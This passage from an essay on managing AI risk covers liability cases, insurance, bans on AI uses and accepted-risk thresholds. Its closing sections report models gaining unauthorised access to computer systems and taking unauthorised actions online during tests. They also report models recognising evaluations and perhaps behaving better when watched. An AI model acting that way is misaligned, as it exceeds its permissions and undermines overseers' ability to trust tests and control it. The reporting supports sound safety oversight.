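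It is sensible for the provider to take on copyright risk because it chose the training data and designed the filters, so it can do more about the cause than the customer can. The contract's requirement to keep the filters on is also a form of mitigation. But a copyright indemnity doesn't cover false medical advice from the model or an agent deleting a customer database, and its value is limited by the provider's ability to pay.

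Contracts can also shift losses to the party with less control. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves the losses caused by its AI agent with the customer. The bank can do more than its customers to make the agent reliable, so this weakens the incentive that Weil wants to create.

### Liability law

A small Canadian case shows how existing law can move a loss back to the company. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

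In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that reasonably relying on it had led to a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives, including its chatbot, told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

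Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, although commentators often cite the case as a warning about generative AI. The decision also leaves open whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected the airline. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's defence based on its contract terms because the airline did not supply a copy of the relevant part.

The refund covered most of one passenger's loss and did nothing for anyone else the chatbot had misled. C$812 wouldn't pay for much engineering either. A year before the ruling, an Air Canada employee had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and written that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Liability for small losses creates a strong incentive only if many people claim, and most people wouldn't pursue an airline for more than a year over C$650.

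The European Union is making some liability claims much easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which now covers software and AI (Covington, 2025), requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products regardless of fault. Manufacturers also remain responsible after the sale for as long as they control the product, and they can be liable for failing to provide a security update, which gives them a direct reason to keep mitigating risks.

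Under the directive, victims still have to show a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, which could be very hard with an AI model. Courts may therefore presume a defect when the damage comes from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after the manufacturer has disclosed its evidence, the victim may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

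Some manufacturers will still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they sold the product. Germany keeps this defence and Finland rejects it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This difference could matter for AI because developers can't fully explain how their models behave.

The directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must pay without proof of fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses someone's money. Discrimination alone isn't grounds for a claim under the directive either, so an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool has to rely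 on other laws.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most are late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*), which brings the total to at least four. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government still had no bill before parliament. The directive does not apply directly, so people in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older law that leaves the status of software unclear.

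The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In October 2026 the centrist parties that support the Commission's president were divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### How an AI insurance policy works

A company pays an insurer a premium, usually every year, in return for a promise to cover certain losses. The company itself pays part of each loss, called the deductible, which gives it some reason to stay careful. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy.

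Suppose a company buys a policy with a deductible of $250,000, a limit of $5 million above that, and an exclusion for copyright claims.

| Loss | Company pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 claim over false advice | $100,000 | $0 |
| $2 million data leak | $250,000 | $1.75 million |
| $10 million judgment over false advice | $5 million | $5 million |
| $2 million copyright claim | $2 million | $0 |

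Buying insurance doesn't always transfer the risk. A $10 million judgment would still bankrupt a company with $3 million in reserve if the company's insurance didn't cover enough of it.

Most insurance for AI losses is "silent", meaning that ordinary policies cover the losses without mentioning AI, according to *Insuring the AI Age* (Lior and Madhok, 2025), an article for the insurance broker WTW. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that some insurers have now begun to exclude AI risks, which gives others an opening to sell policies written for those risks.

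One seller is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranged a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, which are model statements that are false or unsupported by the model's sources. Established insurers back the policy. It is at most the first for AI agents, because the reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018.

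AIUC also wrote AIUC-1, a safety standard for agents. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy, and outside auditors check whether a company meets them. It covers risks that older certificates miss, such as malicious instructions hidden in content and unauthorised actions by an agent. An audit like this could give an insurer the information it needs to offer a discount for good safeguards.

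AIUC has a commercial interest in the idea. It raised $15 million to build a business in insurance, audits and certification, according to Fortune (2025), and its investors include a co-founder of Anthropic, an AI developer. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, though he finished the research behind his 2026 article before joining.

TBPN Digest describes the standard as partly modelled on Moody's credit ratings. The comparison is less reassuring than AIUC presumably intends, because rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008, while collecting fees from the firms that issued them. Weil would address this conflict of interest by making the assessor bear the loss. Under the ElevenLabs policy, however, the established insurers, rather than AIUC, would bear at least some of the loss. Those insurers have more reason than AIUC to demand strict audits. It will take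 years of claims to show whether certified agents cause smaller losses.

### Houses, boilers and reactors

Supporters of AI insurance often appeal to history. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout credits Benjamin Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire problem through insurance that rewarded safer building. Franklin helped found a fire insurer there in 1752. But when the company later refused to cover houses with trees in front of them, a rival opened in 1784 and insured those houses at a higher price. An insurer can demand a safeguard only if its customers can't easily go elsewhere. The rival did well for generations, though, so the original rule may have been too strict.

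Steam boilers are a better example. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. They could find corrosion or a faulty valve and insist on a repair before the boiler exploded. Boilers became safer, though state inspection laws and a common boiler code that engineers published in 1915 also contributed. AI is harder to inspect because a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight, while a boiler changes little in the month after an inspection.

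Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring catastrophic risks. An accident could cost far more than a power company owns. Reddy notes in a newsletter on AI liability that beyond that point, extra spending on safety no longer reduces the company's expected costs. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addressed this partly by requiring operators to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which insurers provided through pools. Under later amendments, all reactor operators must contribute if one operator's accident exhausts its insurance, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. The law also caps the industry's total liability.

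Europe has a similar layered system. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reports that under the Paris Convention, at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the national level and €300 million from member states jointly. The paper warns that applying this system to AI could lead to disputes over what counts as an AI incident, a problem that rarely arises with radiation releases.

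Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the nuclear model to the most capable AI systems. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes and near-catastrophes, up to a limit covered by compulsory insurance. Weil objects to the limit. He thinks it makes sense for compensating victims, but that developers also need a reason to prevent damage above it.

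Weil seems right about the incentive, but an unlimited debt that a bankrupt company can't pay helps neither victims nor safety. Compulsory insurance would at least guarantee some money and involve an insurer with a financial interest in preventing harm. The nuclear record can't settle the question, because strict safety regulation accompanied the insurance and their effects are hard to separate.

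### The evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a more recent test of whether insurers improve their customers' safety, and for many years the results were disappointing. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) collected more than 100 American policies, along with insurers' questionnaires and pricing formulas. Many insurers charged a flat rate or based the premium on a company's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated formulas took account of security measures. Under the simpler pricing, a company could improve its security without paying any less, which creates moral hazard.

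*Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly concluded that cyber insurance had done less for security than policymakers had hoped. Competition was partly to blame, because an insurer that asked more of customers than its rivals did could lose the sale.

Ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, caused heavy losses. From about 2020, insurers raised their prices, and many refused to cover companies without basic protections such as backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This is good evidence that insurers can change what companies do, but they did so only after years of selling policies on easy terms and losing money on them.

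It is less clear whether insurers demanded the right safeguards. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their computers were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. Companies that used multi-factor authentication, which insurers had pushed much harder, were only about 1.4 times less likely. Well-run companies probably do many things right at once, so these figures don't prove that either measure caused the difference. But insurers had thousands of cyber claims to learn from by then. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they still lack basic data on how often AI losses happen and how large they are, so they must largely guess which safeguards deserve a discount.

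## The case for not building or using some AI systems

People who add safeguards or buy insurance assume that an AI system will go into use. Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) asked when a system should not be built or used in *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, a one-page outline for a session at a conference on fairness in computing. Most research in the field had looked for ways to adjust models and systems, and Barocas and colleagues wanted more discussion of "how, when, and why to say no". They also asked who should decide, since an engineer who objects to a project usually has no say in whether it goes ahead. NIST lists the outline as a reference for Manage 1.1, the decision on whether to go ahead with a system, and warns that AI may not be the right solution to a given problem.

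Any one of three arguments can be enough to rule out an AI system: its purpose is wrong, it could cause permanent harm, or nobody knows how to make it safe enough.

### Purposes that are wrong however well the system works

Suppose a government wants software that picks out members of a religious minority in street-camera footage so that the police can follow them. The first version misses 20% of them, and engineers cut that to 1%. By the usual standards they have improved the system, but the police can now follow more people. Making the software equally accurate for men and women wouldn't reduce the harm either.

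Tatman (2020), in *What I Won't Build*, a talk to language-technology researchers, said she had once believed that language technology should work equally well for everyone, but later decided that asking "should this be built at all" mattered more than reducing differences in accuracy between groups. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, acknowledge a related criticism, that technical work on fairness often treats unjust conditions as fixed. They still think computing can help, for instance by measuring a social problem or showing that software can't solve it.

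The argument is harder to apply when one technology has many uses. Face recognition software can find a missing child or identify a protester. Banning the software would also prevent the good use, while banning only the bad use requires someone to check what each user is doing.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Restoring people's privacy is much harder than refunding an airline fare. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, which is fake sexual imagery of real people made with AI. Of those 50, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women members.

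The links varied in seriousness. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Others appeared on pages that showed their biography or portrait beside a link to an AI tool for making such images. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages on websites that no longer existed, so some traces remained even after a successful removal. New rules in the United States and Britain require the removal of such images within 48 hours. This limits the damage, but anyone can copy an image in seconds. Shultz and colleagues therefore want the EU to act against the tools as well as the images.

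The risk of permanent harm is also a reason to delay a system that might be safe. Suppose a system would produce benefits worth $1 million a year for ten years, but has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $50 million of permanent harm. Releasing it now is worth $7.5 million on average, which is $10 million minus 5% of $50 million. Testing it for a year would mean losing $1 million of benefits, but if the tests reliably revealed the flaw, the developer could cancel the project before release. Ignoring the cost of the tests, waiting is worth 95% of $9 million, or $8.55 million.

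If the developer could repair the damage for $5 million, releasing the system now would be worth $9.75 million, and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if the tests revealed nothing, because the developer would lose a year of benefits and still face the same risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument in 1974 about developing wild land. This reasoning supports a pause for research much better than a permanent ban.

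### Systems that nobody knows how to make safe

Campos and colleagues would require developers to pause when their safeguards are too weak, and some employees of leading AI developers think their companies have already reached this point. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) found that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

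Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, but researchers had yet to find reliable technical solutions, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of the Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*. Faisal lists three options that employees were debating, and each would avoid a different part of the risk.

| Option | Risk it avoids | Risk it leaves |
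|---|---|---|
| Keep future models for internal use | Misuse by customers | Theft; a model that acts against instructions inside the company |
| Sell narrower products to limited groups | Much of the misuse by the public | Misuse by approved customers; the same internal risks |
| Stop training more powerful models | New dangers from greater capability | Dangers from existing models and from rivals that continue |

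Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. The first point is clearly right. A developer's staff may give a model access to code, computers and confidential files, so a model that is hard to control could do serious damage even if it is never released. Internal use also gives outsiders less chance to discover problems. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

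The report records what employees believe and does not estimate the risk. But these employees know the models better than almost anyone else, and when the companies replied, they did not dismiss the concerns.

### Keeping driverless cars off freeways

Avoidance can apply to only some uses of a system. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents behind the order: three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

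The department had already tried mitigation, but it imposed the ban because cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions and earlier restrictions. The ban will remain until Waymo proves that it has fixed the problems, according to Focal News' *California DMV Bars Waymo Robotaxis From All Freeways, Citing Safety Hazards* (2026). Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, which the order didn't cover. Safety problems had now halted its California freeway rides twice in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

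Sataua (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that city service continued and that Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week. City streets have construction zones too, so the order leaves some of the same risk in place. But a car that makes the same mistake at 25 miles an hour will usually do less damage than one at 65. The order therefore removes the most dangerous conditions while keeping most of the service.

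### The benefits that avoidance gives up

The main objection to avoidance is that the task usually still has to be done, often by people who do it worse. When driverless cars are banned from freeways, many passengers will ride with human drivers instead. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study in which Waymo's cars were safer overall than human drivers. If they are also safer on freeways, the ban could cause crashes.

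The same problem arises in offices. Suppose caseworkers at a benefits agency refuse 800 of 10,000 valid claims, and software would refuse 500. If the agency rejects the software because it makes mistakes, 300 more people will lose money they are owed.

Supporters of avoidance can reply that the agency has more than two choices. Having a second caseworker check each refusal might cut wrongful refusals to 300, fewer than with the software. But the agency has to be able to afford the extra caseworkers. If it rejects the software and never hires them, it will still make the same 800 errors.

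The total number of errors also doesn't show who suffers from them. If one caseworker wrongly refuses a claim, another may approve it, but the same software will probably refuse it every time. If the software's errors fall mainly on people with unusual work histories, those people could be worse off even though the agency makes fewer mistakes overall.

The objection is strong for useful tasks such as driving, diagnosing illness or paying benefits. Anyone who wants to stop such a system should have to say what will replace it. The objection hardly applies to software for persecuting a minority, because a less effective system would be an improvement.

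### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Organisations sometimes abandon a system they have already built. Amazon gave up an experimental hiring tool trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers made it neutral to those terms but couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, since even the choice between softball and baseball can suggest an applicant's sex. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

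Facebook's withdrawal was much larger. In November 2021 its parent company, Meta, announced that the social network would stop using face recognition to identify people in photos and videos, and would delete the face templates (numerical descriptions of faces) of more than a billion people. Meta cited public concern and unclear regulation. The decision made Facebook less useful to blind users, because automatic descriptions could no longer name the people in a photo. In 2024 Meta began testing face recognition again, this time to catch fraudulent adverts that used celebrities' faces. A company can thus withdraw a system while it waits for better rules or a better use.

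In 2022 researchers at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab examined 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. Common reasons included doubts about whether the systems worked, criticism from campaigners, press investigations and lawsuits. Because the researchers studied only these systems, they couldn't tell how many harmful ones remain in use. But their findings suggest a limit to voluntary avoidance, since an organisation has its own reasons to drop a system that doesn't work but may need outside pressure to drop one that works well and harms other people.

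### What European law prohibits

A legal ban is the strongest form of outside pressure. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited eight practices since February 2025, though most of the prohibitions have important limits.

| Prohibited use of AI | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people into bad decisions | Only if significant harm is likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Only if significant harm is likely |
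| Scoring people by their social behaviour or character | Only if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Collecting face images from the internet or security cameras to build databases | Only if the collection is untargeted |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are exempt |
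| Inferring traits such as race, religion or politics from biometric data | Some labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data is exempt |
| Identifying people in public places in real time for the police | Some searches for victims and serious suspects, and responses to grave threats, are exempt |

Most of these rules ban a technology only for certain purposes or in certain places. For example, a call centre may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions from their voices, but the ban doesn't cover its customers. This keeps some useful applications legal, but authorities must find out how an organisation uses its software.

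A ninth prohibition, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026, along with a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who led work on the law, argued from wrong purpose. He said in *AI Act*, the Parliament's press release on the vote, that nudification apps have "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission relied more on permanent harm, saying in the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

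The new rule covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person in sexually explicit activities. It requires consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

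The rule also applies to general image generators and chatbots. Early in 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made large numbers of sexual deepfakes, including some of children. Koever explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026) that a general system remains legal if it has adequate technical safeguards to prevent such images. The law therefore requires avoidance for apps designed to undress people in images, and mitigation for chatbots with many other uses.

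The effect of the new bans will depend largely on which safeguards count as adequate. OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of real people, but Koever notes that users can get around the blocks. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. The bans will be even harder to enforce for models that anyone can download. Under the new rules, someone who deliberately removes such a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the modified system, but the authorities first have to find that person.

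### Whether the bans work

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only site that appeared to have gone was governed by Estonian law.

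A site could be online without breaking the law if it has effective safeguards. Mantzarlis tested the safeguards of ten sites by giving them a realistic AI-generated picture of a person who didn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites seemed to rely mainly on checkboxes and warnings that asked users to confirm consent. Using a fictional person avoided harming a real one, but it meant the test couldn't show directly that the sites would process a real person's photo without consent. Mantzarlis suggests letting testers use real photos that people have donated for this purpose.

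These results cover only the first day, so they can't show whether the ban will eventually work. But few of the biggest sites withdrew voluntarily, although their operators had known about the deadline for months. Enforcement was also at an early stage, as the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act only in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Ireland's AI office was five months old when the ban began, and Austria had not yet named an authority, according to a press release from the Austrian Green party, Grüne (2026).

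Public bodies don't always obey bans. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that police in San Francisco and Austin, which restrict their officers' use of face recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The newspaper found fewer than 20 such searches over several years, so the bans may have prevented many others.

Authorities may have more success with the companies that nudification sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites used services from mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google. A year earlier, Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, found no apps made specifically for nudification in Apple's and Google's app stores, although Google's search engine still led users to the websites. The Commission evidently isn't satisfied that the stores are free of such apps, because on the first day of the ban it asked both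 companies and Meta what they were doing to stop them from spreading. A small offshore site can change its name and carry on, but Apple, Google and Meta don't want to put their large European businesses at risk.

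## The case for accepting the risk that remains, up to a stated limit

An AI system in use still carries some risk after its developer has added safeguards and bought insurance. The people who run it accept that risk, or at least live with it. Supporters of acceptance want them to accept it openly, by stating in advance how much risk they will bear and what they will do if the risk exceeds that limit.

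### When more mitigation costs more than it saves

No useful system is free of risk. Doctors prescribe drugs with known side effects, and a chatbot can avoid every wrong answer only by refusing to answer. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop reducing the risk.

Suppose an AI assistant makes 1,000 harmful errors a year, each costing someone $500. A round of checking costs $50,000 a year and catches 80% of the errors that reach it.

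| Round of checking | Errors left | Harm this round prevents | Cost of this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Second | 40 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Third | 8 | $16,000 | $50,000 |

The third round costs three times as much as the harm it prevents. The company could do more good by spending that $50,000 on reducing another risk and accepting the 40 errors left after the second round, although it may not be entitled to accept them on its customers' behalf.

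Safeguards can also do harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the public version, Fable 5.1, blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests because the company chose a wide safety margin. A programmer who can't get help finding a flaw in her own software may leave it open to attackers. Anthropic gives vetted organisations the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so in effect it accepts more risk from users it has checked, who also have more to gain.

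### Why the limit should come first

Suppose a manager writes down in March that the company will accept up to 40 wrong refunds a month from its chatbot, and that staff will take over refunds if the number goes higher. In May the chatbot makes 55, so staff take over. Without the written limit, the manager could decide that 55 was acceptable, and later decide the same about 80. People tolerate a risk more easily when stopping would mean giving up a product launch, so they can set a limit more honestly beforehand than after the event.

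A written decision also distinguishes accepting a risk from neglecting it. Accepting a risk takes more than noticing it. The Air Canada employee who noted the chatbot's misleading words for a later update hadn't decided that the airline should bear the cost of misleading people in the meantime. An informed decision needs a description of the harm, an estimate of its size, a named person responsible for it and a review date.

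### Ways to set the limit

The most direct limit is a maximum probability of a given harm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1-in-10,000 risk of death per year as roughly the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. An AI regulator might similarly allow each developer a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster of a stated size. A developer at 1 in 20,000 could go ahead, and one at 1 in 5,000 would have to add safeguards or stop. But if 20 developers all operate at the limit and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 1 in 500 a year, or nearly 5% over 25 years. The regulator would therefore do better to set the total risk that society will accept and divide it among developers. Either method requires estimating very small probabilities, and it is doubtful that anyone can do this for new AI systems.

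British safety law also uses a rule that needs no fixed number. Employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting every safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In the example above, the third round of checking costs $50,000 and prevents $16,000 of harm, a ratio of about 3 to 1, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. British nuclear regulators have used ratios from about 2, for low risks to the public, up to 10 for high ones. The company could skip the third round if the ratio were 2, but would have to pay for it if the ratio were 10. The rule is designed to favour safety, but it can permit a large risk if every remaining measure is expensive enough. British regulators therefore combine it with an upper limit on risk that applies regardless of cost.

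Comparing a system with the existing alternative is an easier test to apply. Suppose a hospital's human translators make a serious error in 2% of patient leaflets, and software makes one in 1%. The software passes, but it is also cheap, so the hospital now translates 5,000 leaflets a year instead of 1,000, and serious errors rise from 20 to 50. Whether patients are worse off depends on what happened to those who previously got no translation.

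The comparison is more dangerous when the alternative is another AI model. If each new model is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, ten releases can multiply the risk by 2.6 without any developer breaking the rule. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework leaves some room for this by letting the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

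Developers of the most capable models mostly rely on capability thresholds, like the 60% score on a hacking test in the example from Campos and colleagues. A model's abilities are easier to measure than the chance that it will contribute to a disaster. If a new model scores 55% on that test, but the developer knows that its tests can understate ability by up to 10 points, the developer should treat the model as having reached the threshold.

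Capability is only one part of risk, however. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from one in a million to one in 10,000. If 100 people a year try, the model adds about 0.01 expected weapons a year, or one in a century. If 10,000 people try, it adds about one a year, even though the model's score on a capability test is the same.

### What European rules say about acceptable risk

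Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply, will require providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. Acceptance is thus a normal end to risk management under the Act, but providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", control those they can't eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information and, where appropriate, the training they need.

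Article 9 contains no figure for acceptable risk. A strict reading of "technically feasible" would require even the third round of checking, because the company could do it. But the article also requires an appropriate balance among measures, which gives a provider some room to argue that a measure isn't worth its cost. Providers must also test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a company can't choose its pass mark after seeing the results.

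The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025, has more detailed rules for the most capable models. For each large-scale risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, a developer that signs the code normally defines tiers of model capability. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The developer must explain why the risk at each tier is acceptable and allow a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act, for instance by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again. Developers that sign must therefore state a limit, but they choose how high to set it.

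### Anthropic's thresholds and its rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's thresholds are a practical example of this. The table draws on the system card for Mythos 5.1 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released three weeks later.

| Threshold | What would cross it | Anthropic's judgment in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Meaningful help for someone with basic technical training in making a known chemical or biological weapon | Crossed |
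| CB-2 | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Not crossed |
| AI research | A sustained doubling, due to AI, of the pace of development | Not crossed |

A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. Anthropic treated both models as having CB-1 capabilities and released them publicly with extra biological safeguards. In that case, the threshold marks the point where the developer must mitigate the risk instead of simply accepting it.

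For misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, Anthropic uses a verbal risk rating rather than such a simple test. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from models in use in the summer of 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating to "low", and it kept that rating for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November.

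The rise followed several incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cybersecurity tests, after an outside evaluator's misconfiguration let them reach the internet. In a separate British government test, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic had removed the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, but it blamed poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It attributed the new rating to increased uncertainty after these disclosures. This change counts in favour of the rating, because a company that always reported the same level of risk would give no information.

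Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which the Mythos 5.2 system card updates, argues roughly that the risk is "low" because the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and the misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about has a low expected harm. It also argues that undetected severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately flawed training, the way Anthropic trained these models and its tests of their behaviour. If some misalignment exists anyway, the report argues, monitoring and security will probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases considered.

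These layers of protection may share a weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine its evidence about both what they can do covertly and how they behave. The company used tools that read a model's internal states and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2's automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. If it makes the model behave better in tests than in real use, the audit understates the risk, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

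Outside reviewers have had limited access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, worked only from Anthropic's own report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any of it, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

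The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is still low. His main complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is about thresholds. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold. In one exercise, teams of experts used it to plan biological research, and graders gave no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But he asks what score would have crossed the threshold. Without an answer, Anthropic's threshold is too vague to act as a limit, and the company can interpret each new result after seeing it.

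Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate may not measure quite what the threshold does, and METR (2026) separately judged that Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Still, 1.9 is so close to the threshold of 2 that any reasonable safety margin would count it as crossed. Anthropic had also revised its thresholds for AI research and novel weapons in the August report. A company may have good reasons to revise a limit as it learns more, but a limit is much less useful if the company changes it as models approach it.

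Outsiders also can't tell from the word "low" how much risk Anthropic has accepted, or how much more it would accept before holding a model back.

### Preparing society for failures

Limits on individual models matter less if someone else will release a similar model anyway. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad range of defences, only one of which is making models behave as intended. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

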